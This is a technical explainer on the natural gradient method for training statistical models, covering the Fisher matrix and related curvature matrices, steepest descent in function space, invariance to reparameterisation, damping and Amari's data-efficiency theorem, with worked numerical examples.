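# The natural gradient: four justifications and how they relate

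## What the natural gradient is, and the four arguments for it

The natural gradient is a rule for adjusting the parameters of a statistical model, such as a neural network, during training. Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient, a vector of the rates at which the model's error changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The natural gradient method first multiplies this vector by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter and each pair of parameters. This makes steps shorter in directions where a small parameter change alters the predictions a lot, and longer where it hardly alters them.

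Shun-ichi Amari defined the natural gradient in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* (1996) as the direction of steepest descent in a space with its own local measure of distance. The work built on a learning rule from a 1967 paper. Amari's fuller account, *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), is the standard reference for the method and for the theorem that a learner seeing each example only once can, in the long run, match one that keeps them all.

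### Log-loss, gradients and preconditioners

Take a model with a vector of parameters θ. For each input x it gives a probability p(y | x, θ) to every possible outcome y, as an image classifier gives a probability to every label. Its log-loss on one example is

ℓ = −log p(y | x, θ),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average log-loss, L(θ). Statisticians know this as maximum likelihood estimation. It amounts to minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the data and the model. The framework is wider than it may look. As Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, set out, the usual loss for classification is a log-loss already, and squared error is, up to constants, the log-loss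 of a model that predicts a Gaussian with fixed variance.

The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore repeats the update

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where η is the step size. "Fastest" here means fastest per unit of distance in θ, and that distance treats a unit of one parameter as equal to a unit of any other. Nothing guarantees that this is sensible. If one parameter is a length, switching from metres to kilometres changes the path that gradient descent takes, although the model can represent exactly the same distributions as before. Such a change of description is a reparameterisation.

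A preconditioner is a matrix B whose inverse multiplies the gradient before the step:

θ ← θ − η B⁻¹ ∇L(θ).

A small enough step lowers the loss for any positive-definite B, so the choice of B affects how good the steps are rather than whether they go downhill. Setting B to the identity matrix gives gradient descent, setting it to the matrix of second derivatives gives Newton's method, and setting it to the Fisher matrix F gives natural gradient descent. The vector F⁻¹∇L is the natural gradient.

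### Five matrices

Most of the confusion about the natural gradient comes from matrices that resemble F. To define them, let g be the gradient of the log-loss on a single example. Let E_data be the average over the inputs and outcomes in the data, and E_model the average over the same inputs with outcomes drawn from the model's distribution p(y | x, θ).

| Matrix | Definition | What it describes |
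|---|---|---|
| Fisher matrix, F | E_model[g gᵀ] | how far the predicted distribution shifts when θ changes |
| Empirical Fisher | E_data[g gᵀ] | the size and direction of the gradients that real examples produce |
| Gradient covariance | E_data[(g − ∇L)(g − ∇L)ᵀ] | gradient noise: the scatter of those gradients around their mean |
| Hessian, H | E_data[∇²ℓ] | the curvature of the loss |
| Gauss-Newton matrix, G | E_data[Jᵀ S J] | the curvature that remains after replacing the model by its linear approximation |

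In the last row, J holds the derivatives of the model's raw outputs with respect to θ, and S holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs.

The empirical Fisher differs from F only in using observed labels instead of outcomes drawn from the model's predictions, but the two matrices can be far apart. Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" differently, for a matrix with observed inputs and model-drawn outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call simply the Fisher (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*). The table follows the machine-learning usage.

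### The information identity

Under the right conditions several of these matrices are the same matrix. The proof starts from the fact that probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are:

∫ p(y | x, θ) dy = 1.

Differentiate both sides with respect to θ. Since ∇p = p ∇log p = −p g, the result is

E_model[g] = 0.

If outcomes really came from the model, then, the gradients would average to zero. This makes F a genuine covariance, that of the gradients which would arise if the model's predictions were true. Now differentiate again. The second derivative of p is p (g gᵀ − ∇²ℓ), and its integral must also vanish, so

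F = E_model[g gᵀ] = E_model[∇²ℓ].

This holds at every θ and involves no observed outcomes. It requires the loss to be the log-loss of the same distribution that generates the outcomes, and p to be smooth enough that differentiation and integration can be swapped. A uniform distribution whose endpoint is a parameter is not smooth enough.

Next suppose that the model is correct: for some θ₀, the distribution p(y | x, θ₀) is the true distribution of outcomes. Let E_data average over that true distribution rather than over a finite sample. At θ₀ there is then no difference between E_data and E_model. The Hessian E_data[∇²ℓ] equals E_model[∇²ℓ], which is F. The empirical Fisher equals F for the same reason. The mean gradient is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing, and the gradient covariance equals F as well:

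F(θ₀) = H(θ₀) = gradient covariance at θ₀.

Curvature, gradient noise and sensitivity of the predictions are different things, and at this one point a single matrix describes all of them.

Some of the equalities hold under much weaker conditions. The empirical Fisher equals the gradient covariance plus ∇L ∇Lᵀ, so the two agree wherever the gradient of the loss is zero, even if the model is incorrect. The Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices agree at every θ, even if the model is incorrect, provided that S does not depend on the outcome y. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that this holds whenever the model's outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family. This covers squared error with fixed variance and the standard classification loss.

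The Hessian equals G plus a term that multiplies the loss's derivative with respect to each output by the curvature of that output in θ. This extra term is zero if the outputs are linear in θ or if the model fits every example exactly. It also averages to zero at θ₀ when the model is correct or, for squared error, when just the mean prediction is correct.

Even when a model has the correct mean, the covariance of its gradients can differ from the Fisher matrix, because the scatter of the gradients depends on the scatter of the outcomes. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of estimating the mean of some data by least squares, which treats the data as Gaussian with unit variance. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian are then both the identity matrix. At the optimum, the gradient covariance equals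 the covariance of the data, which need not be the identity, and collecting more data does not bring it any closer.

Thomas and colleagues also show that, in general, the squared distance between F and H, and between F and the empirical Fisher, is at most a constant times the χ² divergence between the data distribution and the model's. This bound can be weak even when the average loss is low, because a single outcome to which the model gives far too little probability can make the χ² divergence enormous.

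Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher approaches F at the minimum only if the model can represent the true distribution and there are enough examples, relative to the model's capacity, to recover the true parameters. A large network that fits its training set almost perfectly violates the second condition. The gradient on each example shrinks towards zero, so the empirical Fisher does too, while the Hessian generally does not.

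### A two-parameter example

Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening, and Recipes and Tricks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. The model describes two independent quantities, y₁ and y₂, each Gaussian with variance 1. Two parameters, a and b, set their means:

mean of y₁ = 3a + b/3, mean of y₂ = a/3.

The parameterisation is deliberately bad. The data come from the model with a = b = 0, so the optimum is (0, 0), and up to a constant the expected loss is

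L(a, b) = ½(3a + b/3)² + ½(a/3)².

The Fisher matrix F has rows (9 + 1/9, 1) and (1, 1/9). It is constant because the means are linear in a and b. For the same reason, and because the model's variance is correct, the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the gradient covariance all equal F everywhere. Only the empirical Fisher differs from F away from the optimum.

The eigenvalues of F are about 9.22 and 0.00134, so its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is about 6,900. A step of length one along the sensitive direction, which is mostly a, changes the model's predictive distribution by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A step of the same length along the insensitive direction, which is mostly b with a small compensating change in a, changes it by 0.0007 nats.

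Training starts at (1, −1), where the gradient of the expected loss is about (8.11, 0.89). Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of this vector, so it moves b below −1, when b should rise to 0. A longer step can't make up for the poor direction, because any fixed step size above 0.217 makes the iteration diverge. With a step size of 1/9.22, which removes the error along the sensitive direction in one step, the first step lands at about (0.12, −1.10). Each later step removes about one part in 6,900 of the remaining error, so halving it takes about 4,800 steps.

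The natural gradient at the same starting point is (1, −1). The loss is quadratic with its minimum at zero, so its gradient is F times (a, b), and multiplying by F⁻¹ gives back (a, b). One step with η = 1 reaches (0, 0).

This advantage matters mainly when the goal of training is to find the values of a and b, rather than to make good predictions. The first step of gradient descent reduces the gap between the expected loss and its minimum from 3.61 to 0.0008. The thousands of steps that follow correct an error in the parameters that barely affects the predictions, so someone who wants only good predictions could stop after the first step.

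The single perfect step also depends on the example's loss being exactly quadratic and F being constant. Without those properties, a step in the correct direction can have a badly wrong length. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, construct a family of distributions over four outcomes in which the exact natural gradient is known and the task is to raise an average while keeping the KL divergence from the starting distribution below 0.1 nats. In the most explicit case, the usual quadratic approximation gives a step of length about 2,900, but the divergence reaches 0.1 nats at a length of about 6. The full step would produce a divergence of about 8,600 nats. One of the four outcomes has a starting probability of about one in a billion, too small to affect the Fisher matrix much, but its weight grows exponentially along the step.

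### Four justifications

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, mainly study a different method. They measure the distance between two neural networks by how much their outputs differ on the same inputs, and they penalise training steps that move a network far by this measure. A similar penalty, with KL divergence in place of the difference in outputs, leads to the natural gradient. In what they call an aside, they observe that "variants of the natural gradient have appeared with many justifications", and they name four: data efficiency, a bound on regret during learning, faster optimisation, and the benefits of whitened gradients. The passage discusses only two of these further: data efficiency, which they trace to Amari, and whitening, which they connect to a long line of normalisation techniques.

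The four arguments do not all start from the same matrix. The argument from data efficiency concerns how accurate an estimate a given number of examples can support, and it uses F. The argument from speed concerns how few steps it takes to reach a low loss, so it naturally uses the curvature of the loss, H or G. Whitening is a linear change of variables that turns some matrix into the identity. Sohl-Dickstein applies it to the parameters, using F, whereas Benjamin and colleagues describe it in terms of the covariance of the gradients.

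The regret argument differs most from the other three. Regret is the total loss of a learner who predicts as the data arrive, minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. Bounds on regret need not assume that any model is correct. AdaGrad, a widely used optimiser with a regret bound, builds its preconditioner from the gradients it has observed, so the preconditioner is related to the empirical Fisher rather than to F.

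At the true parameters of a correct model under log-loss, the information identity removes most of these differences, so an argument for one matrix also supports the others. Nearly all of training happens away from the true parameters, usually with an incorrect model, so each matrix needs its own argument.

Benjamin and colleagues hint at a principle that might unite the four arguments. They write that whitening and normalising "ensure that parameter space is a better proxy for function space", where function space is the space of input-output functions that a network can compute. The general principle would be that a step should be measured by how much it changes the function rather than by how far it moves the parameters. That principle may be enough to yield all four arguments, or some of them may need premises of their own.

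## Steepest descent in function space

A short calculation derives the natural gradient from a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. It also shows why the method depends little on the choice of parameters and where the argument for using it has a gap.

### From a penalty on change to the natural gradient

A step d takes the parameters from θ to θ + d. Benjamin and colleagues derive the natural gradient by adding a penalty for changing the model's output distribution:

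L(θ + d) + c · KL(d).

Here KL(d) is the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the step, averaged over the inputs, and the positive number c controls how heavily this divergence is penalised. Minimising this expression exactly is generally as hard as the original training problem. The derivation therefore replaces each term with the simplest approximation that is accurate for small steps.

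For the loss, a straight line is enough: L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀd. The penalty needs a second-order approximation, because KL(d) is zero at d = 0 and never negative, so its slope there is zero. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the average increase in log-loss on outcomes drawn from the old model:

KL(d) = E_model[ℓ(θ + d) − ℓ(θ)] ≈ E_model[g]ᵀd + ½ dᵀ E_model[∇²ℓ] d.

The information identity supplies both averages. The first is zero and the second is F, so

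KL(d) ≈ ½ dᵀFd.

Swapping the old and new distributions in the KL divergence changes only terms of third order and above, so its asymmetry does not matter for small steps.

What remains is to minimise ∇Lᵀd + (c/2) dᵀFd. Its derivative with respect to d is ∇L + cFd, and setting this to zero gives

d = −(1/c) F⁻¹∇L.

This is a natural gradient step with step size η = 1/c. (Benjamin and colleagues print the result without the minus sign, which would send the loss uphill.)

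A fixed budget for change leads to the same direction. If the step may use at most ε nats of KL divergence, the best choice under the same approximations is

d = −√(2ε / ∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L) · F⁻¹∇L,

which differs from the penalised step only in length. As ε goes to zero the approximations become exact, and Martens uses this limit to show that the negative natural gradient is the direction of steepest descent when KL divergence measures distance. With ordinary distance in θ as the penalty, the same argument gives gradient descent.

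### Pulling a distance back from outputs to parameters

KL divergence is one choice among many. Grosse (2021), in *Chapter 3*, of a set of course notes on neural network training, gives the general recipe. Let z be the model's raw outputs for an input, and choose a function ρ(z, z′) that is zero when the two outputs are equal and positive otherwise. A small step d moves the outputs by about Jd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to θ. Averaged over the inputs, the resulting change is approximately

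½ dᵀMd, with M = E_data[JᵀAJ],

where A holds the second derivatives of ρ at z = z′. The curvature of the network itself drops out, because it multiplies the slope of ρ, which is zero when the outputs are equal. Grosse's name for M is a pullback metric: it takes a measure of distance between outputs and carries it back to the parameters. The update is the same as before, with M in place of F.

If ρ is KL divergence, A is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution and M is F. If ρ is half the squared difference between outputs, A is the identity and M is the average of JᵀJ, which corresponds to the squared L2 distance between functions. The two metrics agree for a model that predicts a Gaussian with unit variance, but not for a classifier. For a yes/no classifier whose raw output is the log-odds of "yes", KL divergence gives A = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes". A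 is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small shift in the log-odds produces about 25 times less KL divergence when the classifier is nearly certain.

Small changes to a model's parameters can produce only certain changes in its outputs. Nouy and Somacal (2026), in *Natural gradient descent with momentum*, describe the natural gradient as a projection onto these available changes. When the loss is half the squared distance to a target function, the ideal change is the target minus the current function. The natural gradient step with η = 1 is the available change closest to this difference. If the outputs are linear in θ, one such step reaches the best function the model can represent.

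Grosse illustrates the benefit with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a narrow, curved valley. Gradient descent bounces between the valley's sides and makes slow progress along it. The function is a squared distance applied to the outputs of a nonlinear map, and gradient descent on those outputs would reach the minimum in one step. This approach doesn't work for neural networks, because there is generally no way to find the parameters that produce a given set of outputs. The pullback metric requires only the map's derivatives, and on the Rosenbrock function, steepest descent under this metric follows a path similar to that of gradient descent on the outputs.

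### Invariance to reparameterisation

Grosse shows how much a change of units can disrupt gradient descent, using a linear regression with an input that records time in minutes. Recording the time in seconds makes the input 60 times larger, so its weight must be 60 times smaller to give the same predictions. The gradient with respect to the new weight is 60 times larger, and a given change in that weight has 60 times the effect on the predictions. With the same learning rate, gradient descent therefore moves the predictions 3,600 times as far.

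The natural gradient avoids this problem, and the proof covers any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Write θ = ζ(γ), where γ is the new parameter vector, and let K be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to γ. By the chain rule, every gradient with respect to γ is Kᵀ times the gradient with respect to θ. The gradient of the loss becomes Kᵀ∇L, and the Fisher matrix, an average of outer products of gradients, becomes KᵀFK. The natural gradient in the new parameters is therefore

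(KᵀFK)⁻¹Kᵀ∇L = K⁻¹F⁻¹∇L.

A small change dγ changes θ by K dγ. Multiplying the natural gradient in γ by K gives F⁻¹∇L, the natural gradient in the original parameters θ, so both parameterizations lead to the same change in the model's predictions.

The last step of the proof is exact if ζ is affine or the steps are infinitesimal. For a finite step under any other change of parameters, K gives only the first-order effect. Martens bounds the discrepancy by the square of the step's length times a constant that depends on how sharply ζ curves.

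A one-parameter example shows how much a natural gradient step can depend on the parameterization. A model predicts a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1. The true mean is 2, and training starts at θ = 1. A natural gradient step with η = 1 moves θ to exactly 2. If the model is parameterized by γ instead, with θ = e^γ, training starts at γ = 0 and a step with η = 1 moves γ to 1, which gives θ ≈ 2.718. With η = 0.1, the two parameterizations give θ = 1.100 and θ ≈ 1.105, so a step one tenth as long reduces the difference by a factor of more than 100.

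The Fisher matrix is not the only matrix that gives invariant updates. Martens shows that every matrix of the form E[JᵀAJ], including the Gauss-Newton matrix and the empirical Fisher, transforms in the required way. The Hessian does so only in special cases, such as linear changes of parameters, because a nonlinear change adds a term that depends on the gradient and on the curvature of ζ. Invariance also does not guarantee a good direction, since a step along +F⁻¹∇L is equally invariant but raises the loss.

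### When the Fisher matrix is singular

The derivation so far assumes that F is invertible. F is not invertible if moving the parameters in some direction leaves every prediction on the data unchanged to first order. Large networks have many such directions. A regression with a single output must have them whenever it has more parameters than data points.

If the gradient and F come from the same data, these directions usually cause no serious problems. A change in θ that affects none of the predictions does not affect the loss either, so the penalised problem still has a minimum. It has infinitely many minimisers, all with the same first-order effect on the training predictions. Martens, and Nouy and Somacal, choose the one with the smallest Euclidean length, which the pseudo-inverse of F gives by inverting the non-zero eigenvalues and leaving the zero ones at zero. This choice makes the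 method depend on distance in θ again, and it can matter for inputs outside the training data, where the minimisers may give different predictions.

Estimating F on one batch of examples and the gradient on another is riskier, because the gradient may then have a component in a direction where the penalty from F is zero. In that case, the penalised problem has no minimum.

Eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero cause trouble too, because their inverses are huge and can produce steps far too long for the approximations to hold. Nouy and Somacal list three remedies:

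- A cutoff ignores every direction whose eigenvalue is below a threshold ε.
- Damping, also known as Tikhonov regularisation, replaces F by F + εI, where I is the identity matrix.
- Flooring raises the eigenvalues below ε to ε and leaves the rest alone.

Damping is equivalent to adding a second penalty, on the squared length of d. The step is close to the natural gradient when ε is very small, and close to a short gradient descent step when ε is very large. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, one step with ε = 0.01 still removes 99.9% of the error along the sensitive direction. The same step removes only 12% along the insensitive direction, because ε is more than seven times the eigenvalue of F there.

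Martens prefers damping to a smaller step size, because a smaller step size shortens the step in every direction, including those where it was already a sensible length or too short. Evidence from Martens's earlier Hessian-free optimiser supports this preference, as damped steps made much more progress than undamped steps rescaled to their best length. However, damping makes the method lose some of its invariance. In the minutes-and-seconds example, changing the units multiplies the weight's entry in F by 3,600 but leaves ε the same.

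### Function distance during training

The choice between measuring distance in θ and measuring distance between functions would not matter much if the two tracked each other closely. Benjamin and colleagues tested whether they do by training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. They measured function distance as the L2 distance between the predicted probabilities on the same images, and a few hundred images were usually enough to estimate it to within a few per cent.

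The ratio of function distance to parameter distance fell during training, meaning that a parameter change of a given size altered the function less later on. The ratio levelled off near epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), around when the test error stopped improving, although the network was still moving in both parameter space and function space. For most of training, the function moved less in epochs when the parameters moved further. Removing batch normalisation and weight decay, two common training techniques, altered some of the trends, but the ratio still changed considerably during training.

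These measurements show that distance in θ does not reliably predict how much the function changes, but they give less support to the natural gradient in particular. If the ratio only changes over time, an ordinary learning-rate schedule can adjust the step size to match. The reason to use a matrix is that the ratio differs between directions at a single moment, which one ratio of total distances cannot show.

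Hilbert-constrained gradient descent, an optimiser that Benjamin and colleagues built on function distance, starts from an ordinary SGD step. It measures how far that step would move the outputs on a separate batch of 256 examples, then adjusts the step to reduce the movement. It needs no Fisher matrix or matrix inverse, but even one such correction raises the number of passes through the network from two to five.

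The 2018 results were mixed. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and the learning rate that suited SGD, the new rule was ahead of SGD while the learning rate was high but had no advantage after it dropped. With the initial rate tripled, the rule reached slightly higher test accuracy than SGD but lower training accuracy. The paper suggests that the rule may need its own learning-rate schedule. It does not compare the rule with Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients.

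The other test was sequential MNIST, in which a recurrent network reads an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time, here in scrambled order. The new rule beat SGD, and making more corrections per step improved it further. The rule did worse than Adam, but adding the correction to Adam's steps improved on Adam alone. Limiting function change therefore helped both optimisers on this task, although neither comparison included the natural gradient.

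A further experiment compared measuring changes in a network's outputs directly with approximating them using the Fisher matrix. A network learned eight versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order, and the aim was to keep it from forgetting the first. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the parameters in proportion to the diagonal entries of F, a simplified form of ½ dᵀFd. Benjamin and colleagues instead stored 1,024 old examples and penalised changes in the network's outputs on them. Their penalty preserved more accuracy on the first task than elastic weight consolidation, but less than Synaptic Intelligence, another method that penalises parameter changes. They tuned their own penalty for the task but took the settings for the other two methods from earlier papers, so its advantage over elastic weight consolidation is weak evidence that direct measurement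 works better.

### Optimisers from function space in 2026

King, Berzins and colleagues (2026) start from function space more systematically in *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning*. They train networks to represent three-dimensional surfaces that must satisfy geometric constraints, such as zero mean curvature. They use a linear approximation of the constraints to choose the best step in function space, then project that step onto the changes the network can make. This gives the Gauss-Newton method in parameter space.

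In 20 minutes of training on surfaces of minimal area, their method reached a lower loss than Adam, although it completed only about 8,000 steps while Adam completed 17,000. On the design of a jet engine bracket, Adam did not produce a usable shape until they capped the most troublesome term in the loss, and their method still did better with the cap in place. Networks for such tasks may need only a few thousand parameters. Solving the matrix equation directly takes time proportional to the cube of that number, so larger networks need faster solvers.

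Nouy and Somacal apply the same thinking to momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. A finite natural gradient step departs from the ideal path because M changes along the way and the loss may not be quadratic in the function. Information from earlier steps may help correct this error. Ordinary momentum reuses the previous change in θ, but the same change in θ may have a different effect on the function at the new point. Their method carries over the previous change in the function and projects it onto the changes now available. On a time-series prediction task with a network of ten hidden units, momentum methods of this kind reached the target error in less than half the iterations and time that the plain natural gradient needed. One of the variants that need less computation diverged on a classification task until Nouy and Somacal halved its momentum.

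The evidence is weaker for larger networks. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) handles the singular metric by working with one loss per training example. At each step, it looks for the smallest parameter change that would bring every loss in the batch to zero under a linear approximation. This requires the pseudo-inverse of a matrix with one row per example and one column per parameter, which is far smaller than F when the batch is small. By default, the rows are gradients of single-example losses, so the implied metric is the empirical Fisher, up to scale, rather than F.

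On small regression, image and text tasks, Sven beat many of the 14 optimisers in the comparison but was never clearly the best. It did poorly on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a standard image network, for reasons its authors do not understand. It also did poorly in a trial with the language model GPT-2-small, though they had not tuned it for that run.

### What steepest descent leaves open

Martens objects that the geometric argument gives no obvious reason why a natural gradient step should make more progress than a gradient descent step when both step sizes are well chosen. Each method takes the steepest direction under its own measure of distance, and training aims to lower the loss, not to keep the KL divergence small.

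The two-parameter example shows how little steepness can matter. If both methods take a small step with the same KL divergence from the starting point (1, −1), the natural gradient lowers the loss by only about 0.01% more than gradient descent. After the first full step of gradient descent, the two methods point the same way, and the natural gradient is faster from there only because its step is about 6,900 times as long. Such a long step is safe because the loss in this example curves exactly as F describes, which is not part of the steepest-descent argument.

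Stronger claims for the method need similar premises. Bright-Thonney and colleagues write that natural gradients would be "provably the most efficient choice for training" if computing them took no resources, and that under ideal conditions the loss falls exponentially. Steepest descent implies the exponential fall only with further assumptions. It is enough that the steps are infinitesimal, the loss is the squared distance to a target function, and the model can change its function in any direction.

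To answer Martens, the geometric account would need to connect the distance it uses with the behaviour of the loss. One sufficient condition is that, for the steps in question,

L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀd + (c/2) dᵀFd.

In words, the linear approximation may underestimate the loss, but by at most an amount proportional to the change in the predictions. A natural gradient step with η = 1/c then lowers the loss by at least ∇LᵀF⁻¹∇L/(2c). Gradient descent has the same guarantee with the identity matrix in place of F, but its c must be large enough for the most sharply curved direction, which makes its steps too short in all the others. The natural gradient is better to the extent that F matches the curvature of the loss better than the identity does. Martens defends the method on the grounds that F often approximates that curvature well.

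## Data efficiency and the Cramér–Rao bound

An online learner uses each example once and discards it, while a batch learner keeps them all. Amari noted in 1996 that no online rule can beat the best batch method, and that ordinary online gradient descent generally does worse. His efficiency theorem shows that online learning with the natural gradient approaches the performance of the best batch method as the number of examples grows.

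### The lowest possible variance

The Cramér–Rao bound limits how precisely any unbiased method can estimate a model's parameters from a given amount of data. Suppose that a correct model with one parameter θ generates k independent observations, and let T be an estimate of θ computed from them. T is unbiased if its average over all the datasets that the model could generate is θ, whatever the value of θ:

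E[T] = θ.

Differentiate both sides with respect to θ. As in the proof of the information identity, differentiating the probability of the dataset multiplies it by −(g₁ + … + g_k), where g₁ to g_k are the log-loss gradients on the k observations. Therefore

E[−T (g₁ + … + g_k)] = 1.

At the true parameter the gradients have mean zero, so the left-hand side is the covariance between T and −(g₁ + … + g_k). The sum has variance kF, because the observations are independent and each gradient has variance F. A squared covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, which gives

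Var(T) ≥ 1/(kF).

With several parameters, the bound becomes Cov(T) ≥ F⁻¹/k, meaning that the variance of T along any unit vector v is at least vᵀF⁻¹v/k.

If a parameter hardly affects the predictions, F is small and the data hardly distinguish one value from another, so no unbiased method can estimate the parameter precisely. Maximum likelihood estimation on the whole dataset reaches the bound as the data grow, which is called Fisher efficiency.

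### Amari's efficiency theorem

The online natural gradient rule uses a step size of 1/k on the k-th observation:

θ̂_k = θ̂_{k−1} − (1/k) F⁻¹ g_k,

where θ̂_k is the estimate after k observations and g_k is the gradient on the k-th observation, taken at the previous estimate. Amari proved in 1998 that this rule is Fisher efficient. The covariance of its error is F⁻¹/k to leading order.

A short calculation shows why. Let e_k = θ̂_k − θ₀ be the error, where θ₀ is the true parameter vector. Near θ₀ the gradient is approximately linear in the error, plus noise ξ_k with mean zero:

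g_k ≈ H e_{k−1} + ξ_k.

This approximation is where the proof needs the estimate to converge to θ₀. Substituting it into the update gives

e_k = e_{k−1} − (1/k) F⁻¹H e_{k−1} − (1/k) F⁻¹ξ_k.

If the model is correct, H = F at θ₀ and F⁻¹H is the identity. Multiplying by k then gives

k e_k = (k − 1) e_{k−1} − F⁻¹ξ_k.

Each step adds one noise term to the running total k e_k, so

e_k = −F⁻¹ (ξ₁ + … + ξ_k)/k.

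The starting error has dropped out, leaving an average of k noise terms. These terms are uncorrelated because each comes from a new observation. If each has covariance Σ, the error has covariance F⁻¹ΣF⁻¹/k. If the model is correct, Σ = F and the error covariance reduces to F⁻¹/k.

The expected loss exceeds its minimum by about ½ e_kᵀH e_k. Averaged over the noise, this is ½ tr(H F⁻¹)/k, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Since H = F, the trace is the number of parameters n, and the expected excess loss is

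n/(2k).

Each parameter therefore adds 1/(2k) nats to the expected excess loss, no matter how sensitive the predictions are to it. A model with ten parameters has an expected excess loss of about 0.005 nats after 1,000 observations.

### Estimating a mean

The simplest example has one parameter, t. The model predicts a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m = at, where a is a known constant. On an observation y, the log-loss has gradient −a(y − at), and the Fisher matrix is the single number a². The natural gradient step is therefore

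t ← t + (1/k)(y − at)/a.

Multiplying by a gives the corresponding change in the mean:

m ← m + (1/k)(y − m).

This is the formula for a running average. A Kalman filter (a standard method for updating estimates as data arrive) computes the same average for a constant quantity with no prior information. After k observations, m has variance 1/k and t has variance 1/(ka²), each equal to its Cramér–Rao bound. The value of a does not affect the sequence of predicted means.

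Plain SGD on t with the same step sizes gives

m ← m + (a²/k)(y − m).

The kth update multiplies what remains of the starting error by 1 − a²/k. With a² = 0.1, about 47% of the starting error remains after 1,000 observations, and reducing it to 10% takes about 5 billion observations. If the first guess is off by 1, the expected squared error in m after 1,000 observations is about 0.22, compared with 0.001 for the running average.

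SGD could match the running average here by using steps of 10/k instead of 1/k, so with one parameter the natural gradient only sets the scale of the steps. With several parameters, one scale may not suit every direction. Martens analyses SGD with a schedule proportional to 1/k whose scale suits the direction of lowest curvature, with a delay to keep the early steps stable. If the eigenvalues of H are 1, 2, 3, ..., n, the excess loss due to noise is proportional to n²/k rather than n/k. For the two-parameter model introduced earlier, the same analysis gives a long-run excess loss of about 1,700/k, compared with 1/k for natural gradient steps.

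### Four caveats

One of Martens's four caveats to the efficiency theorem is that the proof assumes the estimate converges to the global optimum. That assumption is reasonable for a convex loss and a suitable schedule, but generally not for a neural network. Martens suggests that a similar property may hold approximately near a good local optimum.

The matrix F must also be exact. The proof allows the gradient to come from a single example, but F must average over the full distribution of inputs. For a neural network this usually means a pass over the whole training set at every step, which a learner that discards its examples cannot do. Estimates of F from small batches often work well in practice, although the theorem probably fails for them. A few models avoid the problem because F has a formula. In the 1996 paper, Amari derives one for a single artificial neuron with Gaussian inputs:

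F = c₁I + (c₂ − c₁)uuᵀ,

where u is the unit vector along the neuron's weights, and c₁ and c₂ depend only on the length of the weight vector. The inverse has the same form with 1/c₁ and 1/c₂, so it costs almost nothing to compute.

The theorem also applies only to error in the parameters, while training usually aims for a low loss. Extending the result to the loss assumes that the third-order terms in the loss become negligible on average. Martens calls this assumption unjustified in Amari's proof, because rare but enormous errors could violate it. Restricting the parameters to a bounded region is one way to repair the argument.

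The last caveat is that the model must be correct. The calculation above uses this premise twice, to replace H by F and to replace Σ by F, and the two uses matter to different degrees. If Σ ≠ F but H = F still holds, as in linear and logistic regression, the error covariance is H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k and the expected excess loss is

tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(2k).

According to Martens, this is also the rate of the batch method that minimises the loss over all the examples seen so far. The online natural gradient therefore still matches batch learning when these models are wrong, although the Cramér–Rao bound no longer applies.

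The consequences are worse if H ≠ F. In a direction where F⁻¹H has eigenvalue b, the starting error shrinks roughly as k^(−b). If b is below ½, the squared error falls more slowly than 1/k, as it does for plain SGD in the example of the mean. Preconditioning with H would restore the batch rate, so when the model is incorrect, data efficiency is a reason to use the Hessian at the optimum rather than the Fisher matrix.

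The 1/k schedule assumes a fixed target. If the best parameters drift or jump, later steps are too small to follow them. Amari's 1996 paper proposes a rule that raises the step size when the loss is high and lowers it when the loss is low. For a fixed target that the model can match with zero loss, the paper shows that the squared error still falls as 1/k, but it does not show that the constant is the best possible.

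### Averaging achieves the same rate

The efficiency theorem shows that the natural gradient achieves the best asymptotic rate, but SGD also achieves it if the learner reports the average of all its past parameter vectors instead of the latest one. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved this result for SGD under general conditions in 1992, six years before Amari's full account. Martens gives a more detailed bound for quadratic losses and a constant step size.

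Suppose that each update has the form

e_{j+1} = e_j − αB⁻¹(H e_j + ξ_j),

with a constant step size α and any fixed preconditioner B. Adding up the first k updates and solving for the average error ē gives

ē = H⁻¹ [B(e₀ − e_k)/α − (ξ₀ + … + ξ_{k−1})]/k.

The noise enters only as H⁻¹ times its average, so for large k the covariance of ē is H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹/k. Neither the preconditioner nor the step size affects this term. Martens explains that a larger step in some direction makes each estimate noisier but also makes successive estimates less correlated, and the two effects cancel in the average. For a correct model, the excess loss due to noise is again n/(2k), and plain SGD, where B is the identity, achieves it.

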